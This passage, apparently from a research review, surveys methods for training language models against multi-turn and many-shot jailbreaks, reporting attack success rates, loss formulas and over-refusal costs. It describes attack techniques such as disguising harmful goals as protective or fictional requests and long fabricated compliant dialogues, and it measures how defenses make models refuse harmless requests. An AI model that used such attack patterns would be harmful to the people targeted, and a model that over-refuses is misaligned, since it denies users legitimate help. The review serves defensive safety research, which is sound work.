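Ma and colleagues rewarded only the model's last reply. They argue that most earlier turns are easy, so rewarding every turn would mostly teach the model to handle easy cases. When they spread the reward over all turns, over-refusal dropped to its lowest level, but the model became less safe because it was more willing to comply with everything. They also had to cap the length of each reply. With only an overall limit, the model learned to write long answers to the easy early messages and reach the limit before the difficult one.

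Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, argue instead that harm builds up over a conversation and that a model trained only on last turns is unprepared for the earlier ones. *TRACE* (2026) makes a separate training example from every turn and checks the reply against the correct action for that turn.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the reward for each turn still came from the outcome of the whole conversation, so training could penalize a reasonable early answer for a later failure. Labeling each turn separately avoids this problem but requires someone to decide the right action at every turn.

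### Testing the trained model

After training, the developer measures the attack success rate on the goals set aside earlier, preferably using attack methods that supplied none of the training data. The developer should also measure over-refusal and test the model's general knowledge and reasoning, though several of the best-known projects did not measure over-refusal.

### Preference pairs from successful attacks

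In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) built a training set called Red Queen Guard from conversations in which the user hides a harmful goal behind a claim to be protecting someone. They combined 40 scenarios of this kind with 1,400 harmful actions in 14 categories. They took 20 successful attacks from each pairing of scenario and category, 11,200 in all, and had Llama-3.1-405B write a safe reply to each. They used DPO to train three Llama 3.1 models on this data.

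The attack success rate fell from 19.8% to 1.2% in the 8B model, from 37.9% to 1.3% in the 70B model and from 50.2% to 0.1% in the 405B model. Scores on MMLU-Pro barely changed. When the researchers added 11,500 pairs from a general collection of human preferences, the 70B model's rate fell only to 26.0%. They suggest that the two datasets had conflicting aims. Mixing safety examples into a larger training run may therefore weaken their effect.

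The test conversations were new, but they used the same attack as the training data, so a model could have learned only to recognize that disguise. The safety pairs contained no conversations in which a user really was trying to protect someone. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so the trained models may have become less willing to help worried parents or police officers.

To check the study's automatic judge, people labeled 100 responses. The best of four existing judges agreed with those labels on only 71% of the responses. These judges often misjudged harmful replies that came with a disclaimer. A Llama judge given new instructions agreed on 96%.

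Red Queen Guard trains on the last reply of each attack. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, added earlier turns. They collected conversations with a tree search, which tries many continuations from the same point and records how many end in a harmful reply. That share gives a risk estimate for each turn:

risk = Q / N

MUSE-D applies DPO to the final turns of successful attacks and to earlier turns whose risk exceeds a threshold. A turn's risk is Q/N, where N is the number of times the search passed through that turn and Q is the number of those passes that ended in harmful help. At each selected turn, the model is shown the danger and rewrites its own reply to be safer. The exact threshold is unclear because the paper sets it at 5, but Q/N can't exceed 1.

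Yan and colleagues collected the data by attacking Llama-3-8B and used it to train three models. The table shows attack success rates for ActorAttack, an earlier attack method, and for MUSE's own attack.

| Model and attack | Untrained | Standard DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, MUSE | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, ActorAttack | 13.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
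| Llama-3-70B, MUSE | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MUSE | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

On the Llama models, standard DPO had already removed most of the risk, and including the earlier turns improved the result by three points at most. The gain was much larger for Qwen against ActorAttack, but MUSE's own attack still succeeded against the trained Qwen almost half the time. Conversations collected from one model may therefore be a poor substitute for attacking the model that needs protection. Yan and colleagues found little change in knowledge and reasoning, but they did not test over-refusal either. Llama-3-8B's score on a test of conversation quality fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10.

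### Valuing a reply by where it leads

A preference pair records which of two replies is better but not how much better. MTSA estimates the size of the difference by continuing the conversation from each. An attacker model talks to the target model for up to five turns. When a reply is harmful, the target writes a safer version, and the conversation then continues separately from the original reply r and from the revision r′. A reward model scores both finished conversations, R and R′, for harmlessness and helpfulness. Training then minimizes

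[ (1/η) ( log [p_new(r | s) / p_old(r | s)] − log [p_new(r′ | s) / p_old(r′ | s)] ) − (R − R′) ]²

where s is the conversation before the reply, p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and after the update, and η controls how far the model may move in one round. Suppose the conversation scores 0.2 after the original reply and 0.8 after the revision. Training then aims for a gap of 0.6, on this scale, between how much the revision gains and how much the original gains. A revision that merely delays the harm by a turn earns little, because the conversation still ends badly.

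Guo and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and also trained the attacker after each round. The final attacker succeeded in 74.5% of attempts against the original Zephyr-7B, and in 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% against the versions from the first, second and third rounds. Two attack methods not used in training also succeeded less often against Zephyr after the third round, with rates falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Continuing the conversations took about a fifth more tokens overall than training on last turns alone.

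The effect on legitimate requests is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its text reports that over-refusal rose by 5.62%, but in its results table the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests fell from 28.3% to 23.1% for Zephyr and from 34.0% to 25.2% for Llama-2-7B.

### Separating harmful from borderline requests inside the model

A question about how an illegal drug damages the body is harmless, but it shares many words with requests that a model should refuse. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after SFT or DPO, the internal representations of such borderline-safe exchanges were mixed in with those of harmful ones. They argue that this mixing causes much of the over-refusal of harmless requests.

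Their method, X-Boundary, trains the representations directly. A representation is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Two representations have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss has three weighted parts:

L = c_s L_s + c_e L_e + c_r L_r

The separation loss, L_s, is the cosine similarity between the representations of borderline-safe exchanges and those of refusals of harmful requests, so reducing it pushes the two apart. The erasure loss, L_e, is the cosine similarity between a harmful exchange's current representation and its original one, so reducing it makes the model lose the state from which it would have written the harmful answer. Negative cosines count as zero in both losses. The retention loss, L_r, is the distance between the current and original representations of safe exchanges and refusals,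 so reducing it keeps those representations in place. The weights on the separation and erasure losses, c_s and c_e, start high and fall during training, while the weight on the retention loss, c_r, rises.

On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary reduced the success rate of ActorAttack from 58.5% to 16.5%, about the same as SFT (19.5%) and DPO (17.5%), but it caused less over-refusal. On PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, X-Boundary roughly doubled the original model's refusal rate, from 13.7% to 28.7%, while DPO raised it to 41.0% and SFT to 57.3%. Some of this advantage may come from having borderline-safe examples in the training data, which SFT and DPO could use too. When Ma and colleagues trained several methods on identical data, X-Boundary did much better on Llama than on Qwen.

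### A separate model that gives warnings

Developers who can't retrain a model can train a second one to moderate its conversations. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such moderator, called STREAM. Annotators labeled 2,177 attack conversations turn by turn, marking the kind of harm and its severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to explain each label. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce this reasoning and a warning. In use, the moderator reads the conversation and, if it detects a risk, adds the warning to the user's message before the main model sees it. This warning corresponds to the forewarning in inoculation theory, though only the moderator is trained.

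The moderator reduced the average attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%. The published figure of 51.2% is this drop as a share of the starting rate. Results varied greatly by attack method:

| Attack on GPT-4.1 | No moderator | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88% | 18% |
| ActorAttack | 62% | 14% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 90% |

The improvement came from the training, since without it the same small model lowered the average attack success rate only to 79.3%. Other main models benefited less, with the average falling from 84.7% to 58.0% for o4-mini and from 80.7% to 57.3% for a Llama-based model. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the reply the worst possible score out of ten, while Yan and colleagues counted any score below 5. STREAM's rates would probably be higher under the looser rule.

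GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with the moderator, perhaps because false warnings interfered with ordinary questions. Such warnings could arise because the annotators knew each attacker's goal from the start. They could see intent in an opening question that would look innocent to anyone else, and a moderator trained on their labels may warn too early. Kuo and colleagues did not test harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where early warnings would do the most damage.

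### Training an attacker and a defender together

Most of these projects fix their attacks before training, and MTSA updates its attacker only between rounds. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, June 2026) describes a method, AdvGRPO, that switches much more often between training the attacker and training the defender. It trains the attacker for ten steps with the defender fixed, then the defender for ten steps with the attacker fixed, repeating this for up to 500 steps.

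Both models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how they compare. The advantage of an attempt with reward r is

A = (r − μ) / s

where μ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

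A GPT-4.1 judge marks the defender's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it meets the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). For a harmful goal, the attack score is a(c + d)/200. The attacker is rewarded for a high score, and the defender's reward is 1 minus the score. For a benign request, the defender's reward is a × d/100. A relevant, fairly detailed answer with a = 9 and d = 8 gets 0.72, while a flat refusal gets close to nothing. Half of the defender's training requests are benign, so refusing everything would lose about half of the available reward.

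Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender against attackers of two sizes. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates on four sets of harmful prompts, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest |
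|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Trained with 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Trained with 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. AdvGame, an earlier joint training method, protected the same model better on WildJailbreak (8.5%) and DAN (10.3%), but the resulting model answered only 81.2% of harmless XSTest requests. The reward for helpfulness seems to have kept over-refusal low, although training against the stronger attacker still made the defender refuse somewhat more often.

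None of these results measure resistance to gradual manipulation. The defenders in the table trained only against single-message attackers, and all four sets of harmful prompts test single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained attackers that escalate over several turns, and the best succeeded against GPT-4.1 in about 90% of attempts. The method could use such attackers to train a defender, but whether that would work as well as single-message training is unknown.

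### Is a growing attacker a weakened dose?

An attacker that starts weak and improves during training looks like a series of McGuire's weakened counterarguments, each a little stronger than the last.

The AdvGRPO results are evidence against starting with weak attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues normally gave the attacker some training before it met the defender. When they skipped this step, the average success rate of attacks on the finished defender rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak, although the WildJailbreak results varied widely between runs. The 14B attacker also produced a safer defender than the 7B one. The formula for the advantage helps explain why, because it compares rewards within a group of attempts. If the defender easily deflects every attempt, the rewards are all about the same and the defender learns almost nothing, whereas even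 a weak argument can remind a person that a belief is open to attack.

An attack's strength also depends on the model it targets. Red Queen Guard's attacks had all succeeded against some model, so they were at full strength when training began, but they became relatively weaker as the trained models learned to resist them. An attacker that improves during training is meant to stay at about the model's level by finding new weaknesses as the old ones are fixed. This makes it less like a weakened dose than a fixed set of attacks is.

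It is still unclear whether training against an attacker that improves protects a model better than training against a fixed one. In MTSA, the defender improved with every round, but it also received more training. The attacker's average success rate against six untrained models rose modestly, from 58.1% after the first round to 63.9% after the third. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a comparison defender on the same number of conversations from a fixed attacker.

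An attacker's methods can also become less varied as it gets stronger. AdvGRPO's attacker ended up presenting nearly every harmful request as research for a novel, because GRPO kept rewarding whatever already worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping its output varied. One changed almost nothing, while the other varied the wording but not the basic approach, and lowered the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suspect that this lack of variety is why the defender remained vulnerable to the DAN prompts, which use a different style of attack. They suggest adding varied attacks from other sources to the defender's training.

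## Does the protection extend to new attacks and longer conversations?

A model trained against one style of attack may learn to resist only that style, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suspected of their own defender. To check, researchers have to test the model with an attack method that wasn't used to produce its training data. They also have to test it with longer attacks than those in training, since a real attacker can keep going.

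### Training on one attack and testing on another

Two public collections of attack conversations allow a direct test. SafeMTData was released with ActorAttack and contains attacks of that kind. XGuard-Train was released in 2025 with X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models share the work of planning a conversation, writing the messages and scoring the replies.

X-Teaming introduces XGuard-Train, a collection of 30,695 conversations of about five turns each, built from 10,000 harmful goals in 13 categories. The researchers generated two to five attack plans for each goal and ran them against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that fits the conversation and explains why the last request is unsafe. SafeMTData's conversations are just as long but less varied. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, X-Teaming's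 attack plans differed from one another by 0.70 on average and ActorAttack's by 0.28.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on general instruction data, either alone or combined with one of the two collections. They used 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model and training data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming, standard | X-Teaming, stronger |
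|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general only | 44.0% | 80.5% | no figure |
| Llama, general and SafeMTData | 8.9% | 49.1% | 93.7% |
| Llama, general and XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 22.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen, general only | 21.4% | 79.2% | no figure |
| Qwen, general and SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% | no figure |
| Qwen, general and XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% | no figure |

The researchers give two sets of X-Teaming success rates for Llama. The higher rates come from a stronger version of the attack, which allowed up to 50 plans per goal instead of 10 and ten turns instead of seven. The lower rates appear to come from the standard version. Only rates from the same version are comparable, but the researchers' results table lists the higher rates beside the 80.5% for general data alone, which makes SafeMTData look as if it had weakened the model. XGuard-Train lowered Llama's rate by 58 points against the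 standard version. The stronger version would presumably have succeeded against the general-data model at least 80.5% of the time, so XGuard-Train probably lowered that version's rate by at least 28 points.

Each collection protected best against the attack that produced it. How much protection carried over to the other attack depended on the model. In Llama, XGuard-Train more than halved ActorAttack's success rate, and SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's by 31 points. In Qwen, neither collection lowered the other attack's success rate by more than about three points. The researchers suggest that SafeMTData fits one attack too closely. XGuard-Train's variety may well help, but the collection is also much larger, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of size.

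Training on conversations did little against single-message attacks. With XGuard-Train, Llama's rate on a set of disguised harmful prompts went from 25.8% to 23.7%, and Qwen's went from 27.3% to 28.8%. On another set, Llama's rate rose from 10% to 18%, while Qwen's fell from 8.75% to 5.5%.

Other projects had somewhat better results. MTSA and MUSE-D both lowered the success of automated attacks that weren't used to create their training data, although Ma and colleagues found that one of their trained models could still do worse than the original against human attackers. These tests all used existing attack methods, and an attacker who adapts to a published defense will usually succeed far more often than the defense's own tests suggest.

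Jain, Hartmann and Li point out in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks use attacks collected in advance. Their own benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent, reads its response and changes approach in the next round. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so the agents would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test that stopped there.

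### How resistance falls in very long prompts

The clearest measurements of the effect of length come from research on many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker writes a long, made-up dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, adds the real request at the end, and sends everything as a single prompt. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights.

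Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five examples of compliance had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. This shows how a model's resistance weakens as examples accumulate in the prompt, but it is not gradual manipulation, because the model never replies between examples.

The researchers measured resistance by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. A high NLL means that the reply is unlikely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

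NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt. C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how fast that resistance falls as examples are added, and K is a lower bound on the NLL.

If K = 0 and α = 0.5, then NLL = C/√n. If the attack starts to work when the NLL falls to 1, where the harmful reply has a probability of about 37%, the attacker needs C² examples. Training that doubles C from 8 to 16 would then raise the number of examples needed from 64 to 256, but the attack would still work.

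Lowering α changes how fast resistance falls. With C at 8 and α at 0.25, the attacker needs 8⁴ (4,096) examples. The table gives the NLL in each case.

| | 1 example | 16 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples | 4,096 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C = 16, α = 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C = 8, α = 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |

To halve the NLL, the attacker has to multiply the number of examples by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect. Raising K would also help the defender, because some resistance would then remain no matter how long the prompt was.

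When K is zero, the power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. C determines the line's intercept, and α its slope. If a defense only raises the intercept, the attacker needs a longer prompt, but the attack can still succeed on models that accept prompts that long.

### Can training change the slope?

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether SFT or RL, raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent α. They then tried what amounts to inoculation-style training. In one experiment, they used SFT on harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, then tested the model on attacks with up to 30. In another, they added attacks with up to ten examples to the RL training of a smaller Claude 2.0 model. The intercept rose again, but the exponent stayed about the same and K did not change noticeably.

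The SFT experiment also included prompts full of harmless replies. After enough training, these no longer made a harmless reply more likely, because the model already gave one without them. Harmful examples still increased the likelihood of harmful replies as strongly as before. The model had apparently learned a safer default while keeping its tendency to copy the examples in its prompt.

Anil and colleagues found power laws for harmless tasks too, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Removing the weakness might therefore damage a useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also learned faster from the examples, so their resistance fell faster.

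Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. Every attack in the training data ended with the model breaking the pattern and replying appropriately. This training flattened the slope substantially. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely.

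The replies also improved. After 48 examples of insults, the original model replied appropriately 4% of the time and the trained model always did so, according to a Claude model acting as judge. Appropriate replies to harmful requests rose from 56% to 98% when the requests came from the same source as the training data, and from 71% to 99% and 79% to 96% on two sets from other sources. The trained model also learned a harmless new task from examples as well as the original did, so there is less reason to worry that the training damages in-context learning.

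Ackerman and Panickssery think their training data explains the disagreement. In half of their attacks, the made-up dialogue used invented speaker labels instead of the markers the model normally sees. They found that the protection did not extend beyond the training set without these examples.

Attack length could also explain the difference between the findings. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so some of their test attacks were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful answers and 65 of insults, but tested on no more than 48. Both findings could be correct if a model resists attacks up to the lengths it was trained on and becomes less resistant beyond them.

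Even within that range, the trained model's resistance to one set of harmful requests still declined a little as the number of examples grew. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would start to give way at about 256 examples, which would take about 32,000 tokens, roughly four times the context limit in their set-up. They argue that the slope is unlikely to steepen with more examples, since Anil and colleagues saw the same trend continue into the hundreds of examples. If it did steepen, they suggest that training on longer attacks might help.

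Estimates of this kind depend on the shape of the curve. According to *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a plain power law. A power law goes to infinity as the number of examples approaches zero, so C is only a rough guide to how a model treats a request with no examples. A line that looks straight over a few dozen examples may also bend as more are added.

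Some defenses against many-shot attacks need no training. Anil and colleagues put a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. When they instead started the prompt with examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, the rate fell only to 54%. Kanaan and colleagues also found that a forewarning did at least as well as a message with worked examples. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether their warning made the model less useful.

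### How much history a multi-turn attack needs

Most multi-turn attacks are far too short for these power laws to matter much. Successful X-Teaming attacks took about four turns and 1,600 to 5,300 tokens on average, depending on the target. The model's earlier replies could still matter over such a short exchange. The attacker may also be using the turns to find out which wording works.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took conversations in which an attack had succeeded, removed the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest run of final messages that achieved as much as the full attack.

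In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, an average of 51% of the messages were enough for the attack to work. In more than half of the successful two-turn attacks, the last message worked by itself. The pattern was similar for a second attack method that uses a trained attacker.

The early turns still help the attacker, who wrote the later messages after reading the replies to the earlier ones and might never have found them otherwise. But once those messages exist, the target often gives in to them without having made the first concessions. The agents in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues had no memory of previous rounds, so an attacker could gain from extra rounds there only by learning what to try next.

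The result also qualifies the case for training on long conversations. If the last two or three messages account for much of an attack's effect, a developer may get most of the benefit from examples of that length. Wei and colleagues found some support for this with TurnGate, a defense that decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue. TurnGate normally trains each decision on the rewards from all the turns that follow. It did almost as well when they used only the reward from the decision's own turn and adjusted the blocking threshold. TurnGate is separate from the model that writes the replies, though, and that model may need more context.

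Persistence does not seem to weaken current models' refusals in short attacks. In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, in the conversations that never produced harmful help, the models wavered somewhat in the early rounds, then settled into refusing by rounds six to ten. Only one of the four successes came after a refusal, when the attacker changed the stated purpose of the request in the second round. OpenAI's observation that safeguards can degrade over many messages concerned users in distress, not attackers.

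### What later training may undo

Developers keep training their models after a safety stage, and customers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Kanaan and colleagues' control models, for example, carried out more attacks after training only on genuine notices. Mixing in other data can also weaken protection, as general preference data did with Red Queen Guard.

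Neither result shows how quickly inoculation-style protection fades, because Kanaan and colleagues started from an ordinary model and Red Queen Guard's two kinds of data were mixed from the start. A direct test would train a model to resist manipulation, fine-tune it on unrelated material, and attack it again at intervals. Neither the X-Teaming researchers nor Ackerman and Panickssery did this with their protected models, so whether protection fades without repetition remains an open question for these methods. Deliberate removal is easier to predict, since anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, as Ackerman and Panickssery note.

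### Larger and newer models

Most public training experiments use models with seven to nine billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger ones. In many-shot attacks, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples, as described above. Small models may also resist some attacks because they fail to understand them. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the usual speaker markers with invented labels, the untrained Llama resisted nearly every attack that sought harmful answers. They suspect it could not make sense of the labels. On Claude 2.0, however, changing the labels seems to have made the attack more effective.

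Wei and colleagues tested several recent models with up to five turns on 159 harmful goals. ActorBreaker is a later version of ActorAttack.

| Model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

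The newer models did better than the older Llama and Qwen models, although X-Teaming still succeeded almost half the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Size alone does not explain the differences, because Muse-Glimmer resisted much better than a Llama model with more than twice as many parameters.

Owiredu-Ashley's attacking model got harmful help from Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models. The comparison was also uneven, because the attacking model refused to write three of its messages to Gemini.

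These tests don't show whether inoculation-style training works in frontier models. They compare finished products, so a low attack success rate could come from training on attacks, from better reasoning, or from filters that check messages before and after the model sees them. Anthropic's multi-turn results for Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same limitation. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to compare two versions of a large model that differ only in whether their training included manipulation attempts.

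### Why reported success rates differ so much

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on how hard the attacker tries and who judges whether the attack succeeded. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five attack methods on the same harmful goals and changed these conditions one at a time.

They first gave each method the budget its inventors had used, up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every method to ten exchanges, with no more than three retries per turn and no fresh starts. For judging, they compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeded only if three different judges all agreed that it had. These are the results for GPT-5:

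| Attack on GPT-5 | Full budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Full budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

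Chain of Attack looks the most dangerous in the first column but ranks third in the last, while Crescendo rises from last to second. Crescendo was the strongest attack against the other three models in the study under the strict conditions.

The choice of judge mattered most for Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, whose own judges answer only yes or no and accept weaker evidence of harm. Judges differ on replies that refuse the final request but still contain useful details, and on replies that discuss the subject without giving real help. Requiring all three judges to agree removes many false alarms but may discard some genuine successes, so the last two columns may not show the true rates.

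Turn limits can matter just as much. The X-Teaming researchers attacked a Llama-3-8B model already trained on SafeMTData. Their attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time with two turns and 92.7% with eight. A developer who tested only two-turn conversations would have thought the training had worked well. The effect may be smaller for stronger models. When Wei and colleagues let failed X-Teaming attacks continue for five more turns, the total success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% against GPT-5.6 Luna and from 46.5% to 54.7% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

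In their review, Ulurmak and Kurban did not find a single protocol that covers the different aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to frontier models. The safest comparison is between a model before and after training, with the same attacker, limits and judge. Zhang and colleagues also warn that rates for commercial models measure the whole system, including any safeguards around the model.

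Even a fair before-and-after comparison depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. If training halves the success rate of each attempt to 2.5%, the overall rate falls by almost half for ten attempts, from 40% to 22%, but by only about a fifth for fifty, from 92% to 72%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, so a patient attacker may do even better.

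## What does resistance to manipulation cost in legitimate help?

A nurse, a novelist and someone planning a poisoning might all begin by asking a chatbot how much of a common sleeping pill is dangerous. The model receives the same text each time, so it can't help the nurse and the novelist without also helping the poisoner. Their later questions may differ. The nurse may ask about treatment, the novelist what a detective would notice, and the poisoner how to keep a detective from noticing, but the last two questions are still similar. Legitimate conversations also tend to move from the general to the specific, so a model trained to treat escalation as a warning sign may refuse ordinary follow-up questions.

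Earlier experiments showed that resistance training can also make a model reject valid corrections or leave genuine tasks undone. When the training targets harmful requests, the main drawback is that the model refuses harmless ones too.

### Seven defenses trained on the same data

The best evidence comes from *ShallowDefend*, in which Ma and colleagues trained their own defense and six others on the same conversations, then tested all seven on attacks and harmless requests.

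Their models assess the user's intent and write down a decision before each reply. In the self-reward version, where the decision is either "comply" or "refuse", a fixed rule checks it at the last turn:

reward = 1 if the decision fits the conversation's known type and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise

The condition about empty replies stops the model from earning the reward by writing "refuse" and then nothing else.

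The written decision has a strong effect on the reply. Ma and colleagues tested this by filling in the decision themselves at the last turn of 104 attacks. When they wrote "refuse", even models that had the instructions but no training always replied safely. When they wrote "comply", those models mostly complied, while the trained models' replies were much safer. A mistaken "refuse" on a harmless request will therefore probably produce a refusal, even if the model could have answered well.

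The six other defenses were SFT, DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D, X-Boundary and SDGO. SDGO is an RL method that rewards a model using its own judgments of what is harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Average safety is the share of attacks that ended in a safe reply, averaged over five test sets. One of these, MHJ, consists of attacks written by people. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that look harmful.

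| Qwen3-8B | Average safety | Safety, human-written attacks | XSTest requests refused | XSB requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| SFT | 59.9% | 35.6% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.0% | 39.4% |
| SDGO | 47.9% | 33.0% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| MTSA | 84.8% | 70.9% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| MUSE-D | 85.7% | 61.5% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 64.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
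| ShallowDefend, self-reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| ShallowDefend, with redirects | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Every defense that made the model much safer also made it refuse more harmless requests, though the tradeoff varied a lot. SFT and MUSE-D led to the same refusal rate on XSB, but MUSE-D was about 26 points safer.

Signal detection theory helps separate better judgment from greater suspicion. If a safe reply to an attack counts as a hit and a refused XSTest request as a false alarm, the self-reward version raised d′, which measures how well the model tells harmful from harmless requests, from about 1.4 to 2.1. It also lowered the criterion c from about 0.8 to −0.4, which means the model became much quicker to refuse. MTSA's d′ was about 1.3, no better than the untrained model's, so it became safer without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart.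 These values may make all the trained models look better than they are, because the attacks were conversations and the harmless requests were single messages.

The self-reward version had similar effects on Llama-3.1-8B. Average safety rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, while refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB. X-Boundary reached 86.3% safety on the same model, with slightly fewer refusals than the self-reward version on both sets.

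Attacks written by people were the hardest to resist. About a quarter of them still succeeded against Qwen3 after self-reward training, whose lead over MTSA on these attacks is within the margin of error. On Llama, the self-reward version replied safely to only 58.5% of them, and the version with redirects to 71.1%.

There are two reasons to be careful with the ranking. Ma and colleagues had to change the settings of four of the earlier methods before these improved Qwen3 at all, and the inventors of those methods might have got better results. The attacks also followed fixed scripts. If the model refused at turn two, the third message arrived anyway, whereas a real attacker would have read the refusal and tried something else. The safety figures are therefore probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

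Scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed under any of the defenses. These results are weak evidence of how much legitimate help users lose, because the tests presented questions as plain text, and safety training has much less effect without the chat format.

### Where the extra refusals come from

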